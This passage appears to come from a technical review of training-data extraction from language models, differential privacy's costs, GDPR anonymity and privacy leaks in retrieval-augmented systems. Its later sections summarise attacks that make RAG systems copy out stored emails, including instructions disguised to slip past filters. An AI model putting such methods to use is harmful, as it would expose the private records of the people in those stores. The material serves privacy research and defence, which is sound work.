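The 41.4% figure comes from OLMo 3, and most of it is harmless. Of 100 matching outputs the researchers inspected, 72 were code or coding exercises. But the models also repeated rare text. When Comma, one of the smaller models, generated text without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a long run of text that occurs only once in the training data. The figure was 5.1% when it was given the beginning of a training document.

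These results also show why an attacker who will take any record has an easier job than one who wants the rest of a particular document. Given the start of a document, the models reproduced its true next 50 tokens only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so only the untargeted attacker would count them as successes.

Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their figures to chatbots, because they tested only base models, which had not been trained for chat. Chat training may make copying more or less common. It doesn't prevent extraction altogether, because a 2026 study they cite extracted books from production models.

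### What counts as extraction

Cooper and colleagues think that judging whether a model has memorised training text requires a proper comparison with similar text the model has never seen. They think two opposing groups of researchers are wrong because neither makes this comparison properly. Some researchers count any training text that a model reproduces as a leak, even a match of a few words. Others argue that reproduction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, because models can also complete real text that was not in their training data.

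One test for memorisation searches for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it finds a shorter prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But it also finds one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. So the test can't show that Llama memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

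Their own test starts with $N$ control passages that resemble the suspected training passage but appeared after the model's training data ended. The researchers calculate the model's probability of generating each one from the text before it. They then compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected passage}}{N+1}$$

and conclude that the model memorised the passage only if $p$ falls below a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls, $p$ can be as low as about 0.02%. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, since another prompt might bring it out.

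Cooper and colleagues applied this comparison to OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model completed 7.54% of the passages when the missing part was 10 tokens long, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%. At 50 tokens it completed 0.74%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. That 0.04% came from a single control passage, which overlapped with the training data. Long matches are therefore much rarer than short ones, but nearly all of them reflect memorization.

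This supports the counts from Nasr and colleagues and from Barmina and colleagues, who both required 50 tokens, although Barmina and colleagues had no matched controls of their own. It casts more doubt on studies of email addresses, which are short and partly predictable. Cooper and colleagues reply to the argument that models complete text they weren't trained on by saying that the training data often contains near-copies of that text.

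The comparison also finds memorised text that no realistic attack would recover. If a model generates a passage with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A passage needs a probability of about 3 in 100,000 per attempt to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. If the probability were $10^{-21}$, an attacker would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for the same chance, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

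For Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the test for memorisation, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractable" only if it passes that test and an attacker could almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of queries. This distinction helps a company that wants to know what outsiders could recover. But which text counts as extractable depends on the attack, and a better attack could recover text that sampling never would.

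### Prompts in another language

Tests in one language can miss leaks in another. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English web pages that contained 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. They gave seven models the 200 tokens before each detail, in the original English and in French, Italian, Spanish and German translations. For a sample of 600 pages, a web search found no copies of the translations, so the models had probably never seen them.

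In English, GPT-J leaked 1,020 handles (11% of those tested), 726 email addresses (15%) and 495 phone numbers (16.5%). Phone numbers leaked at the highest rate in five of the seven models. Nazare and colleagues write that handles leak at the highest rate, but this is true only of the raw counts.

Translation hardly protected handles in models trained on many languages. Llama 3.2 3B revealed 548 handles in English and 501 in Italian. Translation protected phone numbers better, with the same model revealing 388 in English and 103 in Italian. GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English, revealed only 16 phone numbers in Italian. Some of the handles and addresses may again be guesses based on names, which remain in the translated page.

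Rewording the prompt prevented more leaks than translating it, at least in the multilingual models. Paraphrasing the prompts in English cut the number of handles and email addresses recovered to between a quarter and a third of the original number. Most outsiders who attack the company's model have never seen the email to Tom, so they couldn't supply its exact opening. Tests that prompt with the original text therefore probably overstate what such an attacker would get.

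### How often a detail has to appear

A company that fine-tunes a model on its email needs to know how many times a phone number can appear in the data before the model will output it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times. They trained four small models for three passes over the data, then gave each model the text before a planted address or number and checked whether it appeared in the model's answer.

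Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16% of the details that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed only 8% at 20 appearances and 62% at 50. Different details appeared at each frequency, so Noor and colleagues also planted the same 50 details at several frequencies in Gemma 2 2B. The model revealed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

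Noor and colleagues then tested the two parts of DP-SGD separately. Clipping each example's gradient without adding noise greatly reduced Llama's leakage of details that appeared ten times, but it still leaked every detail that appeared 50 times. For Gemma 3, clipping raised the share leaked at 50 appearances from 62% to 83%. With enough noise added to reach ε = 5, none of the four models leaked anything in 9,600 tests, but they lost accuracy by amounts that varied between models. Ten random attempts per detail didn't recover anything either.

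The formal guarantee doesn't explain this result at high frequencies. By group privacy, ε = 5 for one record becomes ε = 250 for a detail that appears in 50 records, which guarantees practically nothing. The protection worked in these tests, but a stronger attack might still succeed. Differential privacy in pre-training didn't protect the fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned VaultGemma without added noise, it revealed 46% of the details that appeared 50 times in that data.

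These experiments support using differential privacy when a company fine-tunes on data that repeats personal details. The evidence is much weaker for details that appear only once, such as a single email, because even undefended models rarely revealed them. That result comes from small models, simple attacks, and fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights.

### Why the estimates disagree

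How much the attacker already knows can matter more than which model they attack. Nazare and colleagues extracted 16.5% of phone numbers from GPT-J when they supplied the preceding text from web pages. Using one query each time, Nakka and colleagues extracted 4.1% from the same model with the preceding text from Enron emails, and 0.2% with only a name.

Requiring an exact match also lowers the count. When More and colleagues accepted text that was 95% similar to the original, the share of long passages they extracted doubled. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token changes in each 50-token passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that could be extracted within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to at least 18.7%. Near-matches should usually count as privacy leaks, since a spelling mistake in the email about Dana wouldn't protect her. But looser matching also makes accidental matches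 more likely, so near-matches still need a comparison with unseen text.

Most of these rates are averages, and the usual scores don't reliably show which records are likely to leak. Noor and colleagues tested whether such scores could separate the details that leaked from those that didn't in the undefended and clipped models. A score based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A recent membership-inference attack reached only 0.54, although it was very good at distinguishing training data from new data in some of their other tests. A company that used this attack to find its most exposed emails would mostly pick the wrong ones.

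Fine-tuning data usually leaks more than pre-training data. In a test by Nakka and colleagues, an attacker with only a name and 256 queries recovered 14% of email addresses from the original model and 58% from the fine-tuned one. Low leak rates for web text are therefore weak evidence that a model trained on a company's own email will leak little.

### From a tiny rate to a number of people

If each of $N$ records can be extracted with probability $r$, an attacker can expect to recover $N \times r$ of them. Suppose the rate for the company's 500,000 emails is one in 100,000, far below almost every rate reported above. The expected number of leaks is

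$$500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 5.$$

If each of 500,000 emails independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking, the chance that at least one can be extracted is $1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{500{,}000}$, or 99.3%. The same rate would expose about 1,000 people in a collection of 100 million web pages that each describe a different private person.

An audit could easily miss all five emails. If the company tested 1,000 emails chosen at random, the chance of including any of the five would be only about 1%. It would have to test about 225,000 to raise that chance to 95%. A company could realistically test its entire mailbox, but a developer training on web-scale data can test only a small sample. Even a complete test covers only the attacks that the company thought to try.

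Whether leaking five emails in 500,000 justifies differential privacy depends on what those emails contain. Simpler defences are probably enough if they are lunch invitations, but if one of them contains the marigold password, the low average leak rate doesn't help the company.

### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that a trained model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which works to keep national regulators consistent, addressed this argument in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), after a request from the Irish regulator. The board rejected the idea that every trained model is automatically anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case.

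For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be "insignificant". So must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to give out personal data from its training set cannot qualify.

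The developer has to document its case. The EDPB lists evidence that regulators may consider, including steps to limit the personal data collected, make people less identifiable, prevent extraction and show that the model resists current attacks. Measurements like those above are therefore relevant, with Barmina and colleagues' approach covering accidental leaks and repeated-query tests covering deliberate ones. The condition about means reasonably likely to be used also fits Cooper and colleagues' distinction, since nobody is reasonably likely to make $10^{21}$ queries.

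Such tests can disprove anonymity much more easily than they can prove it. According to the EDPB, regulators may conclude that a model isn't anonymous if someone can obtain information about identifiable people in its training data by reasonably likely means. Extracting one email about Dana could be enough. A test that finds nothing doesn't rule out that another prompt, language or version of the model would have revealed something, and Che and colleagues have proved that audits can miss text that a model has stored.

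The EDPB's test also covers more than copied text, including membership inference and personal data that the model gets wrong. Barmina and colleagues' software doesn't detect paraphrases, so it would miss a model that described Dana's custody hearing in new words. They say that their method is not a compliance tool and that its scores don't correspond to any legal threshold.

Differential privacy can provide some of the assurance that tests cannot, because its limit covers every possible attack. But "insignificant" risk does not correspond to a particular value of ε. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone still allows a large risk for a fact as easy to guess as a diagnosis, and a regulator would be unlikely to call that risk insignificant. A developer would have a stronger case with both a small ε for each person and extraction tests that found nothing.

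A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to running it, so the company needs a legal basis. That basis could be a legitimate interest, provided the interests and rights of Dana and the other people in the emails don't override it.

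## What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy makes a model less accurate and increases the compute needed to train it. The drop in accuracy is largest when the model is trained only on private data, and much smaller when training starts from a model pretrained on public text.

### Rare cases that a private model must miss

Some loss of accuracy under differential privacy is unavoidable when the data has a long tail, meaning that many kinds of example are rare. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that a learner can't come close to the best possible accuracy on such data unless it memorises some individual examples, and differential privacy limits that memorisation.

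Suppose the company wants a model that forwards each customer's email to one of ten teams, and has 50,000 old emails labeled with the right team. Most are about common problems such as late deliveries, but 8,500 are each the only one of their kind, like a question about import duty on a returned sample. If each of these kinds also accounts for one in 50,000 future emails, together they make up 17% of future mail.

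An ordinary model can learn the right team from one example. A model trained with DP can't depend on one example that much. If it would pick the right team one time in ten without the example, then with the example

$$\Pr[\text{right team}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.1 + \delta.$$

At ε = 1, the model can get at most 27% of these emails right, so it gets at least 73% of them wrong, and those errors make up at least 12% of all mail. At ε = 2, the unavoidable errors fall to about 4% of all mail, and above ε = 2.3 this limit no longer makes any errors unavoidable.

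This same limit stops an attacker from extracting the marigold password. DP treats useful facts and secrets the same way when they appear in only one email. Most facts have far more than ten possible answers, so the limit still matters at larger values of ε.

Feldman's main point is that a model can't memorise only the rare examples that will turn out to be useful, because it has no way to identify them. The question about import duty may come up again every year or never, and a single example looks the same either way.

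Feldman's example has 50,000 samples and 50,000 kinds of item. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is wrong about 15% of the time. The increase is smaller than in the company's case because many of these kinds are rarer than one in 50,000.

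The theory is about labels, so it doesn't show that a good language model must be able to recite its training data. The model has to remember which team handles import duty, but it doesn't need the customer's name or phone number. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features, in which case losing them would harm the model more.

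### Why private training favours small models

The noise adds a further cost, and it grows with the size of the model because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight. With a clipping limit of 1, a noise multiplier σ, a batch of $B$ examples and $M$ weights, the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of

$$\frac{\sigma}{B}\sqrt{M}.$$

Before noise is added, the averaged gradient can't be longer than 1. For a model with a billion weights and σ = 0.61, the noise has a length of about 19 when the batch holds 1,000 examples, and about 0.04 when it holds 518,000. Training a large model privately therefore takes very large batches.

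McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing under these conditions. The number of operations in training is roughly

$$6 \times M \times B \times S \times T,$$

where $S$ is the number of tokens in a sequence and $T$ the number of steps. Anyone who makes the batch a hundred times larger on the same computing budget has to shrink the model or take fewer steps.

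They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights and at 18 levels of noise. From the results they estimated the loss for any combination of model size, number of steps and σ/$B$, which they call the *noise-batch ratio*. A privacy accountant gives the ratio required for a particular ε, dataset and batch size, so they could search for the combination with the lowest loss.

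The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. For training runs of $10^{22}$ operations, the best size was about 100 million weights with DP, compared with about 10 billion without it. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that good values are usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight.

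More computing also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about $10^{20}$ operations, where the best model had only 114 million weights. To reduce the loss further, a developer needs more people's data or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and $10^{23}$ operations.

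Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful guarantee, the best number of tokens per weight was closer to its value at ε = 1 than to the ordinary rule. Aerni and colleagues' results might encourage developers to add noise at that level for its practical benefits, but those developers would still have to plan for a smaller model.

Private training is also slow. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, report that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training. For a billion-weight model, each example's gradient is about four gigabytes at standard precision. Some software stores all of these gradients and runs out of memory, while other software saves memory by calculating them twice.

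The slowdown from private training is shrinking. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the gradient calculation, clipping and noise into one operation on the graphics card. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, private training ran at 90% of the ordinary speed. The method clips each layer's gradient separately, which is easier than clipping the whole gradient. Faster software doesn't reduce the noise, though, so training still requires huge batches.

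### VaultGemma

Google used a modified version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model that it trained with DP from the start. The laws predicted its final loss to within 1%, which is good evidence for them, since McKenna and colleagues had tested only smaller models of a different type.

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. The data is mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, and Google had already filtered out some personal information. According to *VaultGemma*, training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. That comes to 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data.

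The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The dataset has roughly 13 billion sequences, so δ is about one divided by the number of sequences. That is high for δ, but it matters little with Gaussian noise.

A sequence is an odd thing to protect because it may not match anything a person wrote. Google joined short documents together to fill a sequence and split long ones across several. It also sampled documents from its better sources up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence as a separate record. For a page that appears seven times, group privacy gives ε = 14, which allows an attacker's chance of success to rise more than a millionfold. Google sampled each document from most sources fewer than three times, but duplicates on the web can add to the repeats.

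These are some of VaultGemma's scores, in percent, next to those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a larger version of GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

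Google describes this performance as roughly equal to that of ordinary models from five years earlier. The gap is widest in general knowledge, as Feldman's argument would suggest, since many trivia answers appear in only a few documents.

The comparison with Gemma 3 isn't entirely fair to DP, because Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods. But it also understates DP's disadvantage, because the compute used to train VaultGemma could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

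Google tested for memorisation with about a million samples of the training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether the next 50 it produced matched the original, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Google found no matches, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison produced some. Zero matches in a million samples is compatible with a rate of up to about three in a million, which would be nearly 40,000 sequences in a dataset of this size. The guarantee is therefore stronger evidence than the test for text that appears once, but the test is more useful for repeated text, where the guarantee is weak.

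No larger language model trained from scratch with DP seems to have come out since VaultGemma. Noor and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model in November 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, says Google has used the software on models with several billion parameters, but only to fine-tune them.

### Facts that a private model doesn't learn

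A model that hasn't learned a fact may make one up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They used GPT-J, whose training data is public and ends in 2020, so they could be sure later Wikipedia articles were new to it. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science from after the cut-off. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens.

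They then gave the model a title and had it write the article. A second model split the result into single claims and checked each against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that were correct:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
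| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The first row suggests that DP mostly removed the benefit of fine-tuning, which is a milder reading than Ramesh and colleagues' conclusion that DP increases hallucination. On AI topics, the model fine-tuned without DP gained 4.8 percentage points, while the DP models gained 0.9 at ε = 16 and nothing at ε = 8. DP didn't noticeably damage the knowledge GPT-J had from pre-training.

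That is little help to someone reading the articles, because the private models wrote false claims where they could have left things out. Five computer science graduate students also checked claims from a sample of the AI articles. Among the more accurate articles, the real article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, can miss this loss. On many science topics, the model at ε = 16 had better perplexity than the ordinary one but wrote less accurate articles. Perplexity averages over every word, and most words in an article aren't facts. Lukas and colleagues used perplexity to measure usefulness when they compared DP with scrubbing, so their figures may understate the loss from DP.

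Pre-training with DP did more damage. On the science articles, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma had probably trained on these articles, while GPT-2 predates them. On AI topics, VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 (43.2% against 27.7%) but was 8.7 percentage points behind Gemma 3.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, which appeared between one and 60 times in each of 15 passes. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With DP at ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even though some had appeared 900 times in all.

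Those thresholds are probably too pessimistic for a real dataset. The experiment used only 30 facts, or about 580 sentences per pass, and a dataset that small needs far more noise relative to the batch. VaultGemma learned some trivia at ε = 2, presumably because the web repeats it in thousands of sequences. But a company with 500,000 emails is closer to the small experiment than to VaultGemma, and a model trained on those emails has little chance of learning a fact that only three of them mention.

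### Whether rare groups lose most

If private models miss rare examples, people who appear less often in the data will probably get worse service. Suppose a tenth of the company's customers write in Portuguese. The model has fewer examples of each kind of problem in Portuguese, so it depends more on each email.

Feldman works through a similar case with two groups in one dataset, 50,000 examples from one and 10,000 from the other. Each group has 5,000 kinds of example, and the model chooses among ten labels. At ε of about 1.8, the theory predicts that error rates rise by at least 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. When two groups are the same size but one has five times as many kinds of example, that group also loses about twice as much accuracy. The relative increase in errors is greater for the larger group because it starts with fewer. Its error rate nearly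 doubles, from 1.8% to 3.3%, while the smaller group's rises by about a third, from 11.3% to 14.8%.

Feldman cites a 2019 experiment in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed such unequal losses in models trained with DP. Researchers later found the same in compressed models, so DP isn't the only cause. The tests with invented facts suggest a similar effect in language models, but they compared rare facts with common ones, not groups of people.

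One remedy Feldman mentions is a different privacy setting for each group. The Portuguese speakers would then get a more accurate model but a weaker privacy guarantee, and it isn't obvious that they would want that trade.

### Fine-tuning a public model

The company's 500,000 emails are far too few to train a good language model from scratch with DP. The company would do better to take a model already trained on public English text and use DP only while fine-tuning it on the emails, because the model then has much less to learn from the private data.

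Training first on public data can make private image models much more accurate. In a table of published results from Bao and Bindschaedler, the best private accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs without public data is 82.5%, at ε = 8. A model first trained on ImageNet, a much larger public collection, reached 96.7% at ε = 1. For text, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that researchers had privately fine-tuned models such as GPT-2 with modest losses.

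Fine-tuning can also change far fewer weights, which reduces the noise. A popular method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, go further. They first fine-tune the whole model briefly with DP and record how the weights move. From that they pick out a small number $k$ of directions that account for most of the movement, and store them in a matrix $P$. In the main training run they project each gradient $g$ onto those directions, clip it, add noise there, and convert the result back:

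$$\tilde g = P\left(\text{clip}(P^{\top} g) + \text{noise}\right).$$

Adding noise along 1,000 directions instead of to each of a billion weights would make the noise vector about 1,000 times shorter, if the noise had the same strength in each direction. Finding those directions uses up part of the privacy budget, unless the developer finds them with public data.

Zheng and colleagues report accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but such results don't always generalize. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 recent methods for private training, all on images. They matched the published results for every method, but only seven fully delivered the promised improvement on other datasets or models. Because the noise makes results vary from run to run, a single lucky run can be mistaken for a real improvement.

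The most practical recent test is on code. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, started from a four-billion-parameter model that the software company JetBrains had trained on public code. They fine-tuned it to complete code in JetBrains' own internal projects, using LoRA, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

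| | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP, ε ≈ 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | – | 8 million | 80,000 |
| Overlap with the correct code (ChrF++) | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Quality as judged by a language model | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 |
| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| Membership inference (AUC) | – | 0.901 | 0.606 |

The private model kept between 70% and 92% of the improvement, depending on the measure. Grigorenko and colleagues call the remaining differences statistically insignificant, although two of the three are several times larger than the stated margins of error.

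The privacy result is harder to interpret. The private run stopped after 80,000 examples to keep ε at 30, and no ordinary model was trained on the same 80,000 for comparison. Some of the fall in AUC may therefore come from the shorter training. The guarantee is practically meaningless at ε = 30, so the case for this model depends on one attack and an average score, and the average could hide a few badly exposed pieces of code.

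### Synthetic text

A company can also use a privately fine-tuned model to write artificial emails, then train other models on those instead of the real ones. Post-processing doesn't weaken a differential privacy guarantee, so the guarantee also covers the artificial emails, however often the company uses them. The teams that work with these emails don't need to know anything about differential privacy.

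The main problem with synthetic text is its quality. Ramesh and colleagues came close to testing this approach when they had privately fine-tuned models write whole articles. At ε = 8, 68% of the claims about AI topics were wrong, compared with 62% without DP, so most of the errors did not come from DP. In the medical test by Xin and colleagues, artificial notes written with DP were worse than having no notes. Synthetic emails might teach a model how the company's staff write to customers, but they would be a poor source of instructions for restarting the server.

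### Whether public data is public

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a privately fine-tuned model "private", because it can still leak text it memorised from the web. Some of that text is sensitive, such as a phone number that a researcher posted next to a paper so that readers could ask about it. If the researcher asks why a "private" model revealed the number, the developer can only honestly answer that they didn't think it was worth protecting.

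A defender can argue, mostly correctly, that the company hasn't made the researcher worse off, because anyone could already extract the researcher's number from the public model, and that its fine-tuning protects the staff and customers whose data it is responsible for. But later fine-tuning can bring back details that a model no longer readily gives, as Li, Chen and colleagues found in *Sleeping Secrets*. The defence also doesn't answer the complaint about the label, which the company could address by stating which data the guarantee covers.

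Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that public pre-training helps as much as the published results suggest. All ten categories in CIFAR-10 also appear in ImageNet, so a model trained on ImageNet can recognise a cat or an aeroplane before it trains on any "private" photograph. Data that is actually sensitive, such as medical records, may look much less like anything on the web.

The 2026 results fit this criticism well. Private fine-tuning kept most of the benefit on JetBrains' internal code, which resembles the public code its model had already learned from. It kept almost none on the AI articles, which described products that GPT-J had never encountered. The company's mail contains both familiar and new material, so a model could learn the tone and format of a reply under DP, but probably not the names of last month's projects.

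Their third concern is that the models that gain most from public pre-training are too large to run on a phone or laptop, so people have to send their private text to someone else's server to use them. This point was stronger in 2022. A later version of the paper acknowledges the growing interest in small models that run on a user's own device, and a company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines.

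Tramèr and colleagues suggest pre-training only on carefully chosen text, or on text whose owners have agreed to this use, but leave open whether that would work as well. Results with the openly licensed Common Pile suggest that the loss in ability is moderate. VaultGemma addresses the problem more directly by extending a guarantee to the web data too. If the company fine-tuned VaultGemma on its mail with DP, both sets of data would have formal protection, but the company would start from a model that answers only 11% of trivia questions correctly.

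## Whether records in a retrieval store can be protected

Instead of training on its mail, the company could keep the emails in a retrieval store and let a model trained on public text read a few of them whenever someone asks a question. If Dana complained about the email to Tom, the company could delete that entry, and no later answer could draw on it.

*SILO Language Models* (2023) made an early case for this design, mainly on legal grounds. Its developers trained the model only on permissively licensed text and put legally riskier text in a store that the model retrieved from when generating output. They could then trace an output to particular stored sentences and remove the text of anyone who objected. Without the store, the model did poorly on kinds of text that its training data lacked. Adding the store closed much of the gap with Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions.

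Deletion only helps with answers the system hasn't given yet. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) separates the risk people bear when an institution stores their data from the extra risk when it trains a model on that data. A retrieval store avoids the training risk but keeps the storage risk, which adds up for as long as the data stays there. Because the store holds the exact text of every email, a retrieval system only has to find the email to Tom to leak it, even if the model never memorised it.

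### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The usual way to connect a store to a model is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which software compares vectors to find the stored text closest to a question $q$ and adds that text to the prompt. The company first splits its mail into chunks, though a short email can be a single chunk. If the best $k$ matches are the chunks $d_{i_1}, \ldots, d_{i_k}$, then in the notation of Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, the model $\mathcal{L}$ draws each token $y_n$ of its answer from

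$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(q, d_{i_1}, \ldots, d_{i_k}, y_{<n})}{\tau}\right),$$

where $y_{<n}$ is the answer so far and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is.

Many systems add a rewriter to turn the question into several searches, a reranker to sort the results again, or a summariser to condense them. In the basic design, without these additions, a question about a dead server can put the whole email to Tom in the prompt, including the password and the custody hearing. Only the model's training and instructions keep it from copying those details into the answer.

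### How much of a store an outsider can copy

An untargeted attack on such a system steers the search towards records the attacker hasn't seen yet and gets the model to copy out whatever the search returns. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six known attacks on 14 models and four stores, including the Enron emails. They gave each attack 200 queries and measured the leaked records as a share of the maximum that 200 queries could have returned.

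On the Enron emails, the best attack got 88.3% from a system using Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2% from one using GPT-5.1. The same attack got only 6.8% from a system using DeepSeek-V3, where another attack got 64.4%. If each query returned five emails, as the settings suggest, 88.3% would be about 880 emails. The attack on Huang and colleagues' leakiest system generated 100,000 texts to get 656 good reconstructions.

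Even 880 emails are a tiny part of the Enron collection, and copying all of it would take at least 100,000 queries at five emails per query. Small stores are much more exposed. In a longer test, probably on one of the two smallest stores (3,633 and 5,183 documents), the best attack covered 30.4% of the store after 500 queries and 83.7% after 6,000.

Leakage was close to the share of possible records that the searches reached multiplied by the share of queries that triggered copying. With GPT-5.1 and the Enron emails, these were 85.7% and 99%, which gives 84.8%. The measured leakage was 83.2%. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, as did systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved text. The second pattern is awkward because accurate use of that text is the reason for having a store.

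Other kinds of store leak too. Some systems convert documents into a graph of people, things and the relationships between them. According to *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), an untargeted attack on one such system extracted 72.8% of the relationships in a healthcare dataset, although graph systems leaked less of the source documents. A graph of the company's mail might link Dana directly to a custody hearing, so an attacker wouldn't need the email. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) tested stores that include images. By one measure, the systems reproduced up to 65.9% of the items that 2,500 queries retrieved, but that measure also matched 10–20% of unrelated pairs.

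### Defences without a guarantee

An operator can check each question for signs of an attack. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a language model that removed suspicious instructions cut leakage from all six attacks to 2% or less. When the researchers disguised the instructions as a harmless task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6%. A second filter, which blocked answers that closely matched the retrieved text, reduced the worst case to 30%.

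Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared four defences and found that a minimum similarity score worked best. The system returns a record only if it is close enough to the question. This cut one attack's score for reaching new records from 60.9% to 24%. It didn't stop another attack, which asks ordinary-looking questions about the store's subject and scored 24.5% without the defence and 31.3% with it. A stricter minimum stopped nearly every attack, but the system then missed many records that honest users needed.

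### Releasing only shared keywords

DP can also limit what answers reveal about any one document in the store. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang and Wang, 2026) presents DP-KSA, which does this by releasing only keywords that many documents support.

In the main tests, the system retrieves the 80 most relevant documents and has the model answer the question 80 times, each time with a different one. It then counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word. Let $H_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th highest count. The program looks for a number $k$ where the counts drop sharply, using some random noise in the choice, and computes the gap

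$$d_k = H_{(k)} - H_{(k+1)}.$$

Changing one document changes only one answer, so if the gap is above 2, no single document can alter which words are in the top $k$. The gap itself depends on private documents, so the program tests a noisy version of it:

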